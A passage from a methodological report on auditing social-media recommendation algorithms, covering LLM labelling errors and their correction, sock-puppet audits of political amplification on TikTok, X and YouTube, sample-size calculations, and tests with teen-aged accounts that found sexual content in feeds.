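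Once the coders have settled their disagreements, researchers can use the labelled posts to test a classifier or language model. Morosini and colleagues first tried ready-made classifiers for political and polarising content, but these did poorly on tweets from the election period. They then gave gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, their definitions and four worked examples, and asked it to reason before answering. They checked it against 200 hand-labelled tweets but reported no accuracy figure. A random sample of 200 tweets from the chronological feeds would include only about 13 left-leaning ones. If the model found 12 of those 13, its true success rate at finding left-leaning tweets could be anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%.

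A label also has to measure what its name suggests. Pagan and colleagues scored polarisation with a model from a paper on sorting tweets by topic. The average score was 0.45 on Twitter, 0.80 on Bluesky and 0.82 on Reddit, while the share of posts about news and social concerns was 44.6%, 77.5% and 82.3% respectively. These figures are so close that the score may largely reflect whether a post is about news. If so, their finding that language models favour polarised posts may partly reflect a tendency to favour news.

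### How labelling errors hide a doubling

Suppose sexual posts make up 2% of the baseline and 4% of the ranked feed, so the true amplification ratio is 100%. A classifier correctly flags 90% of sexual posts (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 3% of other posts (its false-positive rate).

| | Baseline | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual posts per 1,000 | 20 | 40 |
| Sexual posts the classifier catches | 18 | 36 |
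| Other posts it wrongly flags | 29.4 | 28.8 |
| Observed rate | 4.74% | 6.48% |

The observed rate rises by only 37%. Most of the posts flagged in the baseline aren't sexual, and nearly the same number of false alarms appears in both feeds, which makes the two look more alike. The difference in percentage points shrinks much less, from 2 points to 1.74. An auditor who can't correct for labelling errors should therefore at least report the difference alongside the ratio.

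If the auditor knows both error rates, some algebra recovers the truth. The observed rate is the sensitivity times the true rate, plus the false-positive rate times everything else. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the baseline, this is (4.74 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3) = 1.74 ÷ 87 = 2%. For the ranked feed, it is 3.48 ÷ 87 = 4%. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade answers and explains how to estimate both error rates from a human-labelled sample.

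The correction is accurate only if those estimates are. An auditor who put the false-positive rate at 4% instead of 3% would calculate true rates of 0.86% and 2.88%, so the rate would appear to more than triple. At 5%, the calculated baseline rate would be negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that this happens whenever the observed rate is lower than the assumed false-positive rate. An auditor would need people to check roughly 4,500 non-sexual posts to estimate a 3% false-positive rate to within half a percentage point.

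Rarer categories are even harder to measure. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if only 0.1% of views go to violating posts, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90% make the measured share 90% too high. They therefore tune their prompts mainly to avoid false positives. To find enough true cases without labelling millions of posts, they sample more heavily from posts that an older classifier scores as risky, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. A post with ten times the usual chance of selection counts for a tenth as much. For three of Pinterest's policies, the oversampling raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

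### When the errors differ between feeds

The calculation above assumed that the classifier makes errors at the same rates in both feeds. That assumption can easily be wrong. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that a model may do worse on particular writing styles or demographic groups, even when its overall agreement with people is high.

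A hypothetical classifier wrongly flags 2% of non-sexual posts in English and 10% of those in Portuguese. One in eight non-sexual posts in the baseline is in Portuguese and the rest are in English, so the baseline's false-positive rate is 3%. The ranked feed contains more Brazilian posts, which raises the Portuguese share of non-sexual posts to three in eight and the false-positive rate to 5%. Sexual posts make up 4% of the baseline and 3% of the ranked feed. If the classifier catches 90% of them, it flags 6.48% of all posts in the baseline and 7.55% in the ranked feed. Correcting both figures with the baseline's 3% false-positive rate gives estimates of 4.0% and 5.2%. The auditor would report a 31% increase in sexual posts when the true change was a 25% decrease. The correction would make the error worse, because the uncorrected figures show a rise of only 17%.

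Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same kind of reversal when one language model graded two others. On a set of biology questions, the grader told right answers from wrong ones much better for one model than for the other. Using the same correction for both could produce a confident estimate with the wrong sign. Fiedler's remedy is to measure the error rates separately for each thing being compared. For a feed audit, this means drawing one human-labelled sample from the ranked feed and another from the baseline, and checking the larger language groups separately.

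### How the choice of model changes the conclusion

Language models make different mistakes, so *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes choosing a model as implicitly choosing an error profile. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much this choice matters. They collected 37 labelling tasks from earlier social-science studies and had 18 language models label the texts, with several prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses twice, once with the human labels and once with the models' labels. A typical hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Auditors test the same kind of hypothesis when they compare a ranked feed with its baseline.

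Labels from the best models led to a different conclusion from human labels in about 31% of cases, and labels from the smallest did so in about half. The risk was as low as 5% for detecting humour but above 65% for some models on tasks that included classifying political ideology. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one. When a model's labels showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size was typically far off. For GPT-4o, only 2.7% of these estimates came within 10% of the size found with human labels. An audit that correctly finds that a feed favours right-wing posts may still report an unreliable amplification ratio.

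"LLM hacking" means reaching a wrong conclusion because of choices such as which model and prompt to use, whether by accident or on purpose. Where the human labels showed no difference, someone looking for one could find a statistically significant difference with at least one combination of model and prompt 94.4% of the time. Where there was a real difference, some combination reversed it in 68.3% of cases. With only the seven best models, a false effect was still possible 69.7% of the time. Prompt style, such as including worked examples, accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors, so careful prompting alone is weak protection.

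These models are several generations old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. Baumann and colleagues found that larger models erred less, but with diminishing returns. Many of their datasets were also much smaller than those in a typical feed audit, which helps explain the missed effects. However, adding more posts would not remove a systematic error, and would make any false difference it caused look more certain.

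The researchers found no link between how well human coders agreed on a task and how safe it was to automate, so high agreement doesn't remove the need to test the model. Using 100 human labels and no language model kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. But in the example above, a random sample of 100 posts would contain only about two sexual ones, so an audit of a rare category still needs software to find cases and people to measure how often the software is wrong.

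### When the labeller and the ranker make the same mistakes

If a platform also uses a language model to label or select posts, an auditor who uses the same model may miss the posts it mislabelled. Suppose the platform's model has the error rates from the earlier example, and the platform removes every post the model labels sexual. Out of 1,000 candidates, 40 are sexual. The model correctly labels 36 of them and wrongly labels 29 other posts as sexual, so 935 posts remain, four of them sexual. An auditor who labels these with the same model and prompt will find no sexual content, because the platform has already removed every post the model labels sexual. The usual correction then estimates that −3.4% of the posts are sexual. This is impossible, so the auditor should suspect that the error rates no longer apply.

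A ranker and a labeller can make the same mistakes even if they are different models. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) finds that language models' bias towards socially acceptable answers distorts their estimates of how common a category is. If a ranker is instructed to favour respectful posts, it and a labeller with similar training might both overlook contempt in polite language. The auditor would then report that the ranker had reduced hostility, even though some of it remained in politer wording. This problem affects a ranker like Phoenix less directly, because Phoenix predicts reactions without processing a post's wording, but it returns wherever Grok's labels determine which posts stay in the feed.

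It helps if the models used for labeling come from different companies than the models being audited. Pagan and colleagues tested rankers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used models from Meta and Mistral to infer authors' politics. Morosini and colleagues used OpenAI models both to run their accounts and to label the tweets. This overlap is milder because X's ranker was not an OpenAI model, but the same standard for what counts as right-wing could have shaped both what the accounts liked and what the researchers counted.

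Models from different companies can still share errors. Pagan and colleagues found similar biases in all three companies' rankers and suspect that common training data is the cause. Their two labelling models agreed on 78.9% of judgements about authors, but agreement between models doesn't show that either is right. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of essay scoring, cites earlier work in which combining models was not enough by itself, but pairing two with opposite biases improved the results. An auditor needs human labels to learn which way each model is biased. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests having experts label 5–10% of the material with the same codebook, which would mean at least 10,000 posts in an audit of 200,000.

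Human coding is expensive, and coders have political biases, so an audit should also publish the posts on which its labellers disagree. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing models and prompts in advance and reporting the result from every combination tested. If the measured amplification of right-leaning posts is 25% with one labeller, 12% with another and −4% with a third, readers can see that the choice of labeller determines whether the feed appears to amplify or reduce those posts, and can examine the disputed posts.

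## Can fake accounts reveal political amplification?

Outside researchers can collect feeds without help from a platform or its users by running sock puppets, which are accounts set up to imitate users. The researchers then record what the platform shows each account. Several teams have used sock puppets to check whether TikTok, X and YouTube give one political side more exposure than the other.

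### How a sock-puppet audit works

1. The researchers create accounts, each with a name, a birth date and an email address or phone number. Political audits usually pose as adults, while audits of sexual content also need accounts posing as minors.
2. They give each account a location. Platforms work out where a user is from the internet address and the phone's GPS, so the researchers route the account's traffic through the chosen place and, on a phone, fake the GPS reading.
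3. They train the account, which auditors also call seeding. It watches, likes or follows material of one kind until the ranker has some evidence of its tastes.
4. Software scrolls through the feed and logs every post. The researchers spread the sessions out to avoid the platform's bot detection, and may reload the app before each one so that it doesn't replay posts it has already loaded.
5. The researchers label the posts, with all the risks of error described in the previous section.
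6. They compare the rate of each kind of post between groups of accounts, or between the ranked and chronological feeds of the same account.

The researchers control nearly everything the platform learns about a sock puppet, but they have no such control over real people, whose histories are long, private and partly shaped by what the ranker has shown them.

The comparison also needs a measure of noise. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that two accounts with the same birth date, location and viewing history will still get different feeds. Auditors therefore run twins, which are accounts set up identically. Suppose right-leaning posts make up 20% of one account's feed and 24% of its twin's. If a Democratic account then gets 21% and a Republican account 25%, the gap is no bigger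 than the one between the twins, so it isn't yet evidence of political amplification. With many sets of twins, the auditor can work out how large a gap must be for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Twins can't expose a mistake that both of them share, such as a badly chosen set of training videos.

### TikTok before the 2024 election

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026) is the largest political audit of TikTok discussed so far in this report. Published in *Nature* in May 2026, it is the final version of the study whose labelling task opened the previous section. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 21 new accounts a week on 21 Android phones between 30 April and 11 November 2024. They placed the accounts in New York, Texas or Georgia and gave them ages between 22 and 24. It is unclear which of the ranker designs described earlier was in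 use on TikTok in the United States at the time.

Each partisan account spent a day watching up to 400 videos, for a minute each, from channels that supported one party. The team matched Democratic and Republican channels by followers and likes. After a 24-hour pause, the account watched its For You feed for six days, viewing ten videos an hour for up to ten seconds each. Neutral accounts, which ran only in Georgia, skipped this first day of training. The team attempted 567 of these week-long experiments and kept 323, which yielded 284,093 recommendations.

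Three language models then labelled the videos that had English transcripts, about a quarter of the recommendations. Among the political videos, the share that matched the account's own party was about 11.5 points higher for Republican accounts than for Democratic accounts. The share that favoured the opposing party was about 7.5 points higher for Democratic accounts. The paper gives both figures as percentages, but they appear to be percentage points, because their sum of 19 points is close to the overall skew of about 0.2 that it reports.

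Most of the second gap came from videos attacking the account's own party. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of the classified recommendations to Democratic accounts, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of those to Republican accounts. Praise for the other party was rare, at 2.9% for Democratic accounts and 2.3% for Republican accounts. The criticism of Democrats shown to Democratic accounts was often about immigration, crime or foreign policy.

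These are differences between two groups of accounts, and they don't measure amplification against a chronological feed or a candidate pool. A ranker that treats both parties alike could produce them if the platform had more videos favouring one party. If 60% of a platform's partisan videos favoured Republicans and 40% favoured Democrats, and the ranker doubled the chance of showing any video that matched the viewer's party, a Republican account would get 120 Republican videos for every 40 Democratic ones, so 75% would come from its own side. A Democratic account would get 80 Democratic videos for every 60 Republican ones, or 57% from its own side, which is 18 points lower. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that they can't determine from their data whether supply, TikTok's rules or something else caused the asymmetry.

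They tested whether the skew arose because Republican videos were more popular. For each week, they drew random sets from the videos their accounts had seen so far, giving videos with more likes a better chance of selection. They built other models the same way using views, comments, shares, followers and combinations of these, sometimes favouring recent videos. The paper gives the number of models as 48 in one place and 39 in another. The observed skew was well above every model's prediction, and many models predicted a Democratic lean. On the combined measure that most favoured Republican videos, their advantage would have had to be 9.4 times as large to account for the skew.

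This is good evidence against the idea that TikTok shows everyone whatever is popular. It is weaker evidence against ordinary engagement ranking, which depends on each user's predicted reactions rather than a video's total likes. If young Democrats tend to keep watching videos that insult their party, a ranker trained on viewing time would learn to show them more of those videos, and researchers couldn't detect this from public like counts.

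The team found no sign of this in a sample of 500 comments. Republican-aligned comments made up 12.9% of those under Democratic videos, and Democratic-aligned comments made up 8.5% of those under Republican videos. The difference would have to be in the opposite direction to explain the skew, and it could easily be due to chance. But few viewers comment, and only TikTok has data on how long they watched.

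The choice of training channels is another possible cause. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, whereas the Republican ones leaned towards independent creators. If TikTok groups users partly by the style of video they watch, it may have grouped the Republican accounts with fans of political commentary and the Democratic ones with people who follow politicians. The Republican training videos also contained somewhat more attacks on the other party, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the share of attacks in an account's training didn't predict the share in its later feed. Training several groups of accounts on different channels from the same party would show how much the choice of channels matters. If two Democratic groups differed by ten points, that choice could explain much of the 11.5-point gap between the parties.

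None of this shows whether the amplification was intentional. Yasir Zaki, a co-author of the study, describes the result as "a pattern in outcomes, not intent" (quoted in Dolan, 2026, *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*).

The same team had earlier found a skew to the left on YouTube. For *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023), the researchers created 360 accounts in six groups of 60, from far left to far right, and recorded what YouTube recommended after each video. The opposite results make it harder to argue that the team's methods always find a tilt to the right. They don't show which platform is more biased, because the two audits differed in how they trained the accounts, what they measured and when they ran.

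### Accounts run by a language model on X

After training, Ibrahim and colleagues' accounts watched every recommended video for up to ten seconds regardless of its content, so their behaviour no longer showed any political preference. Morosini and colleagues had a language model choose the actions instead. They wrote 14 personas, each with an age, sex, race, city, level of education and one of the political types that Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, uses to classify voters. Software sent the persona and each post on the screen to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which chose one of four actions (like the post, follow the author, read the replies or ignore it) for the software to carry out.

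The accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024, before X released Phoenix. Each had eight daily sessions of about ten minutes, half on the For You feed and half on the chronological Following feed. The team planned 1,120 accounts, 80 per persona, but many failed X's registration checks and 826 ran. The table compares the two feeds, first for all accounts and then by the persona's politics. The 95% confidence interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

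| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Amplification ratio | 95% confidence interval | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +9.1% to +19.8% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +15.8% to +31.9% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −14.6% to +2.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +23.7% to +41.6% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
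| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +14.4% to +69.7% | +80.3% | −4.0% |

Right-leaning posts rose from 14.9% to about 18.4% of the feed, and toxic posts from 3.9% to about 5.4%. Across all personas, the change in left-leaning posts could be due to chance, but right-leaning personas did see fewer of them. The rise in toxic posts came entirely from the feeds of left-leaning personas.

Right-leaning posts gained about equally in the feeds of left-leaning and right-leaning personas, which Morosini and colleagues interpret as a general tilt to the right. If the ranker had only given people more of their own side, left-leaning personas should have seen more left-leaning posts, but they didn't. A general tilt seems a fair description of the feed, but the cause is less clear. Donald Trump had just won an election, so the strangers whose posts X adds to the For You feed may have been sharing an unusual amount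 of right-leaning material.

The agents' own habits are another possible explanation. They opened the replies to 57% of the posts they saw. If a left-leaning agent kept opening the replies under right-wing posts, X's ranker may have counted that as interest.

The chronological feeds used as the baseline consisted almost entirely of posts from accounts that X had suggested. The language model initially chose accounts to follow from X's page of suggestions, and the agents together followed only 13 more after that. If those suggestions leaned right, the baseline did too, and the ratio understates the full rightward tilt, much as in Lum and Lazovich's toy model.

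### Separating a user's profile from behaviour

In an ordinary audit, an account posing as a 55-year-old differs from one posing as a 25-year-old in both its stated age and what it likes, so the auditor can't tell which of the two the ranker responded to. Morosini and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the language model one description of the user and giving X a different one.

One persona, for example, is a conservative woman in New York with a bachelor's degree, aged between 30 and 49. The design gave a quarter of this persona's accounts profiles that matched the description. Another quarter connected to X through Ohio, a third quarter registered birth dates that made the user 50 to 64, and the rest had a man's name. The prompt was the same for all of them, so GPT-4o went on reacting as the same New York woman. The researchers call the percentage-point difference between an account's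 two feeds the lift, and they compared it across the versions:

effect of a profile detail = average lift with the detail changed − average lift with the original profile

In this design, the accounts follow the same rule for reacting to posts, but their likes can diverge once X shows the accounts different posts. The measured effect includes that divergence.

Averaged over all 14 personas, the profile details had little effect. The team estimated 18 average effects, one for each combination of three profile details and six kinds of post (the five in the table, plus posts by authors with many followers). Two were significant at the 5% level. An older stated age raised the lift for toxic posts by 0.8 points, and a more urban location lowered the lift for polarising posts by 1.6 points. Neither effect remained significant after correcting for the 18 tests.

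An average near zero can hide large effects that cancel out. If a man's name gave one persona 4 points more left-leaning content and another 4 points less, the average effect would be zero even though both feeds had changed. The team therefore estimated the effects separately for each persona, which made 252 estimates. By chance alone, about 13 would be significant at the 5% level, and 26 were. A joint test for each kind of post also rejected the hypothesis that the details made no difference to any persona.

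The averages alone would have suggested that X does not respond to age, sex or location. But each version of a persona had only about 15 working accounts, and joint tests on groups that small can reject the null hypothesis too often. Morosini and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory. The results are a reason to run more accounts per persona in the next audit, but it would be a mistake to quote any single persona's result as established.

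### How many accounts are enough?

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a rise in right-leaning posts from 15% to 18%, close to the one on X. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (known as 80% power). Those two choices supply the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates:

posts per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

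For proportions of 15% and 18%, the required sample size is 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.1476) ÷ 0.0009, or about 2,400 posts in each group. Twelve accounts in each group, recording 200 posts each, would seem to be enough.

They aren't, because the formula assumes that every post is an independent observation. Posts in one account's feed resemble each other. If the ranker decides early on that an account likes election news, hundreds of its posts will reflect that one decision. Statisticians describe this with the intra-account correlation, which is 0 if posts from the same account are no more alike than posts from different accounts, and 1 if they are all the same. The number of posts needed grows by a factor called the design effect:

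design effect = 1 + (posts per account − 1) × intra-account correlation

With 200 posts per account and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95. The auditor therefore needs about 26,280 posts per group (2,400 × 10.95), or about 131 accounts instead of 12.

| Posts per account | Intra-account correlation | Accounts needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.01 | 36 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 131 |
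| 1,000 | 0.05 | 122 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 251 |

Recording five times as many posts from each account reduces the number of accounts needed by only nine. The correlation matters far more, and an auditor can estimate it beforehand from a trial run with several accounts in each group. Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, deployed about 200 sock puppets with different interests around the 2024 election and collected 217,064 distinct videos. At a correlation of 0.05, about 200 accounts could reveal large differences between interests but would often miss a three-point difference, however many videos they watched.

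Comparing two feeds of the same account takes fewer accounts, because much of what is peculiar to an account affects both feeds and cancels out. This helped Morosini and colleagues with their main comparison, but less with measuring the effects of profile details, which required comparing different accounts. Under the assumptions above, the smallest rise an auditor could reliably detect with two separate groups of 15 accounts each would be from 15% to about 24%.

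Running more copies of a persona also can't make up for having few personas. An auditor who runs eighty accounts with one prompt learns a good deal about how X treats that one persona. The 17% fall in left-leaning posts for right-leaning users is based on six invented personas. Morosini and colleagues rightly allow for this by resampling whole personas when they calculate their confidence intervals, but no calculation can add the kinds of people they left out. None of the 14 personas belongs to the type Pew calls Stressed Sideliners, who pay little attention to politics and make up 15% of American adults.

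### Suspended accounts and terms of service

Platforms look for fake accounts and shut them down, so auditors lose part of their sample. The X accounts lasted a median of 12 days out of 24, and fewer than one in ten lasted 21 days or more. In the TikTok study, 43% of the experiments fell short of the team's standard. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the researchers' own account of the work, reports that some of these were lost because the Texas phones lost their internet connection in the summer, while nobody was available to fix them. TikTok stepped up its bot detection after 11 November, which ended the study before the team could see whether the skew outlasted the election.

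Losing accounts at random only makes the result less precise. The result becomes biased if the platform removes one kind of account more than another, for instance if Republican accounts that get a lot of attack videos are more likely to trigger a check. Ibrahim and colleagues guarded against unequal losses by pairing each Democratic account with a Republican one from the same state and week, then using the same number of recommendations from both. To keep enough pairs, they lowered the minimum number of videos to 150, from 500 in their published plan. Morosini and colleagues found no sign that accounts with altered profiles dropped out sooner than the others. A platform could also give suspected bots an unusual feed without suspending them, and neither study's method would detect that.

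Many platforms' terms of service forbid fake accounts or automated browsing. Morosini and colleagues worked with a law clinic and cite the US case *Sandvig v. Barr* as allowing researchers to break such terms. But the case concerned criminal liability under an anti-hacking law, so a company can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the terms don't necessarily rule out collecting public data for research. They note that in 2024 a judge dismissed X's lawsuit against a nonprofit that had tracked hate speech on the platform. Neither team's accounts posted anything, which limited their effect on other users.

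### Do fake accounts see what real people see?

All the TikTok accounts were about a week old, and none of the X accounts was older than a few weeks. Rankers have little data on new users and may rely on other information, such as the user's location or what is generally popular. This can change quickly. On an X account's first day, left-leaning posts were 21.7% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Over the first week they were 6.2% less common, and the figure then stayed about the same. An audit that stopped after a day would have reported that X suppressed left-leaning posts for everybody. The later stability is reassuring about the remaining weeks, but it doesn't show how X ranks posts for somebody who has used it for ten years.

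The effect of training an account also fades. Hosseinmardi and colleagues had YouTube accounts watch far-right videos and then switch to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage. On TikTok, political recommendations jumped after the training and then declined, but stayed above the level of the neutral accounts. If a sock puppet stops showing any preference after training, the result therefore depends partly on how long the auditor keeps recording.

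The most direct check is to compare bots with people. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* (2023) made this comparison for vaccine videos and found that browsers with no history were not a valid substitute for real users. Real users who searched for antivaccine content got more provaccine videos and fewer irrelevant ones than the automated methods suggested.

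Hosseinmardi and colleagues based their bots on real people's viewing. They selected 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans, covering October 2021 to December 2022, and deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four YouTube accounts watched the same first 60 videos. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed a rule, such as always playing the first video in the sidebar. Because the accounts were identical up to that point, the gap between them afterwards estimates what the person's own choices added.

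The accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations watched less partisan content than the ones that copied real people. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. The researchers conclude that, at least since YouTube changed its system in 2019, its recommendations have, if anything, had a moderating effect.

This seems to contradict *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), in which 100,000 sock puppets got recommendations that matched their politics. As the accounts followed the recommendations further, more of the videos came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning accounts.

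Both results can be true because the baselines differ. Suppose a far-right man picks partisan videos half the time, and 30% of YouTube's recommendations to him are partisan, compared with 5% for a new user. YouTube then recommends partisan videos to him six times as often as to the new user, but less often than he picks them himself, so following its recommendations would reduce his partisan viewing. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' comparison with users' own choices is better for deciding whether to blame the recommender for what he watches today. It can't show where his tastes came from, and years of earlier recommendations may have helped form them.

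Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that their feeds had shifted towards their own side over the previous year. This fits the audit's findings, but that year began in March 2024 and included Trump's victory, which could have changed both what people posted and how Republicans felt about their feeds.

Agent-run accounts are meant to behave more naturally than scripts. They do react to what a post says, but they behave unnaturally in other ways. GPT-4o took some action on about 63% of the posts it processed, although it was prompted to act on only one in five. Few people open the replies to more than half the posts they scroll past. GPT-4o also handled each post separately, with no memory of earlier ones, so repeated posts on a subject could not reduce its engagement.

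Evidence on how well such agents imitate people is mixed. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, put 13,835 agents running on the small model GPT-4o mini into a simulated Twitter. Adding news posts to the agents' feeds made them engage with news more, as it had in an earlier experiment with people. The effect was also similar in size after the researchers adjusted for how much news each study added, though the human experiment measured watching and the simulation measured likes, comments, reposts and follows.

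In the simulation, moving news posts up the feed probably affected the agents more than it would affect people. With two added news posts in a feed of 40, news attracted 7.6% of the agents' actions. Moving those two posts to the first and third positions raised the share to 40.8%. Li and colleagues had no human experiment to compare this with. They also cite earlier findings that language models' answers vary less than people's do. If that holds for feeds, accounts playing different people will resemble each other too closely, and an audit will miss some of the variety in what real users see.

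Morosini and colleagues reply that their method needs only a rule for reacting that stays the same across accounts and is realistic enough to trigger X's personalisation, not a perfect imitation of a person. This argument works for the comparison between profiles, because a constant quirk in GPT-4o's behaviour affects both the accounts with a man's name and those with a woman's name, and largely cancels out. It is less convincing for the 23.3% rise in right-leaning posts because, as they acknowledge, the agents' habits helped to train the feed that produced it, and people with other habits might have seen a larger or smaller rise.

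## What do test accounts show about sexual content, especially for minors?

Audits of sexual content often use sock puppet accounts that state a child's age. Many of these audits have no baseline, because any pornography in a child's feed is too much.

Tests with such accounts can support three claims about sexual posts. The posts are *available* if the account can find them by searching. They are *recommended unsought* if the app offers them to a user who hasn't looked for them. They are *amplified* only if the app offers more of them than some baseline predicts. Most of the tests below show that sexual posts were recommended unsought, which is easy to mistake for amplification. It is unclear which ranker design TikTok or Instagram was using in the tests from 2024 onwards.

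### TikTok's search suggestions

In 2025 the campaign group Global Witness opened seven British TikTok accounts with a stated age of 13, on phones reset to factory settings (Nicolaci da Costa, *TikTok searches pushed 13-year-olds toward pornographic content, report says*). The group came across the pornographic content in April, told TikTok, and tested again with four accounts in late July and early August (BBC, *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report*).

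In that second test, the researchers turned on Restricted Mode, which TikTok says keeps out sexually suggestive material, and did no searches of their own. TikTok still suggested sexual search terms. Tapping them led to videos of women exposing their breasts or simulating masturbation and, in the worst cases, to pornographic films that uploaders had embedded in innocent content.

TikTok pointed these accounts to unrequested material, but the suggestions appeared in the search function, not the For You feed, and the videos came up only after a tap. The test had no adult accounts for comparison, so it can't show whether children get fewer of these suggestions than adults. It shows that a safeguard failed, but it used too few accounts to show how often that happens.

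TikTok said it had removed videos that broke its rules and improved its search suggestions. It had already said it took immediate action after the April warning, so the repeat test was worth running. In July 2026 the British regulator, Ofcom, opened its *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with duties to protect children* (2026).

### Teenage accounts on Instagram

The Wall Street Journal and the computer scientist Laura Edelson separately tested Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, using accounts with a stated age of 13, Engadget reports. Most of the testing took place between January and April 2024. The Journal didn't like or save anything, but watched sexual videos to the end and scrolled past the others, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Recommends Sexual Videos to Users as Young as 13, Study Finds* (2024). Meta, which owns Instagram, dismissed the Journal's test as artificial and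 said it didn't reflect how teenagers use the app.

Edelson's *Teen Experiences on Social Media* compared a teen test account with an adult one. "Emma", aged 13, and "Anne", aged 23, followed nobody and used the same viewing rule on Instagram and TikTok. Edelson scored each video 0 if it wasn't racy, 1 if it was suggestive and 2 if it showed lingerie or was explicit, then averaged the scores by viewing time over 40 minutes.

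| App | Score, aged 23 | Score, aged 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram Reels | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| TikTok | 0.54 | 0.05 |

Stated age made a large difference on TikTok but little on Reels, where videos at the top of the scale appeared by the third minute for both accounts. Edelson suspects that TikTok uses a separate algorithm or pool of videos for minors. She describes only one pair of accounts but says her other experiments gave similar results.

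Weighting by time makes the feeds look more sexual than counting videos would. If a user watches five explicit videos for 30 seconds each and skips five harmless ones after three seconds each, the time-weighted score is 1.82, but the average per video is 1. The weighting affects both ages alike, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the scores themselves.

Meta later moved teenagers to Teen Accounts, which filter sensitive content by default. Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds The Reality of Teen Accounts* reports that all five of the Teen Accounts tested, each for two weeks between 10 March and 4 May 2025, received sexual recommendations. A student who posed as a 16-year-old boy that spring told The Washington Post (2025) that he counted at least 28 Reels describing sexual acts in two weeks. Twenty-eight would be 10% of the feed if he saw 280 Reels but 0.5% if he saw 5,600, so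 testers should report the total number of Reels viewed.

Meta announced new teen settings in October 2025, so the spring tests covered the older ones. In *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025), Meta says it drew on public film-rating guidelines and parents' feedback for the new settings.

### Larger audits with several ages

For *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) ran 36 accounts in France, Italy and Sweden, with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40. From 30 December 2025 to 11 January 2026, the accounts scrolled without searching and paused for no more than a second between scrolls, which gave TikTok almost no information about preferences. Sexually suggestive videos still made up an estimated 23.8% of the feed in Italy, 15.8% in Sweden and 12.2% in France, averaged over the four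 ages.

TikTok showed the younger test accounts less of the material that its rules restrict to adults, which includes gambling, alcohol and graphic content as well as sexual content. In Sweden, this material made up 8.6% of the feed at age 13 and 24.5% at age 40. In Italy, the figures were 17.2% and 26.7%.

The difference largely disappeared when the accounts searched for words such as "nudity" and "casino" in their own languages in April 2026. Adult-only material then made up 24–35% of results for the 13-year-olds, close to the adult figures. Because the accounts had searched for this material, the results show only that it was available. Filters can also depend on language. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025), an earlier test with 20 Italian accounts, found that TikTok sometimes blocked searches for "alcohol" for 13-year-olds but returned results for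 the Italian "alcol".

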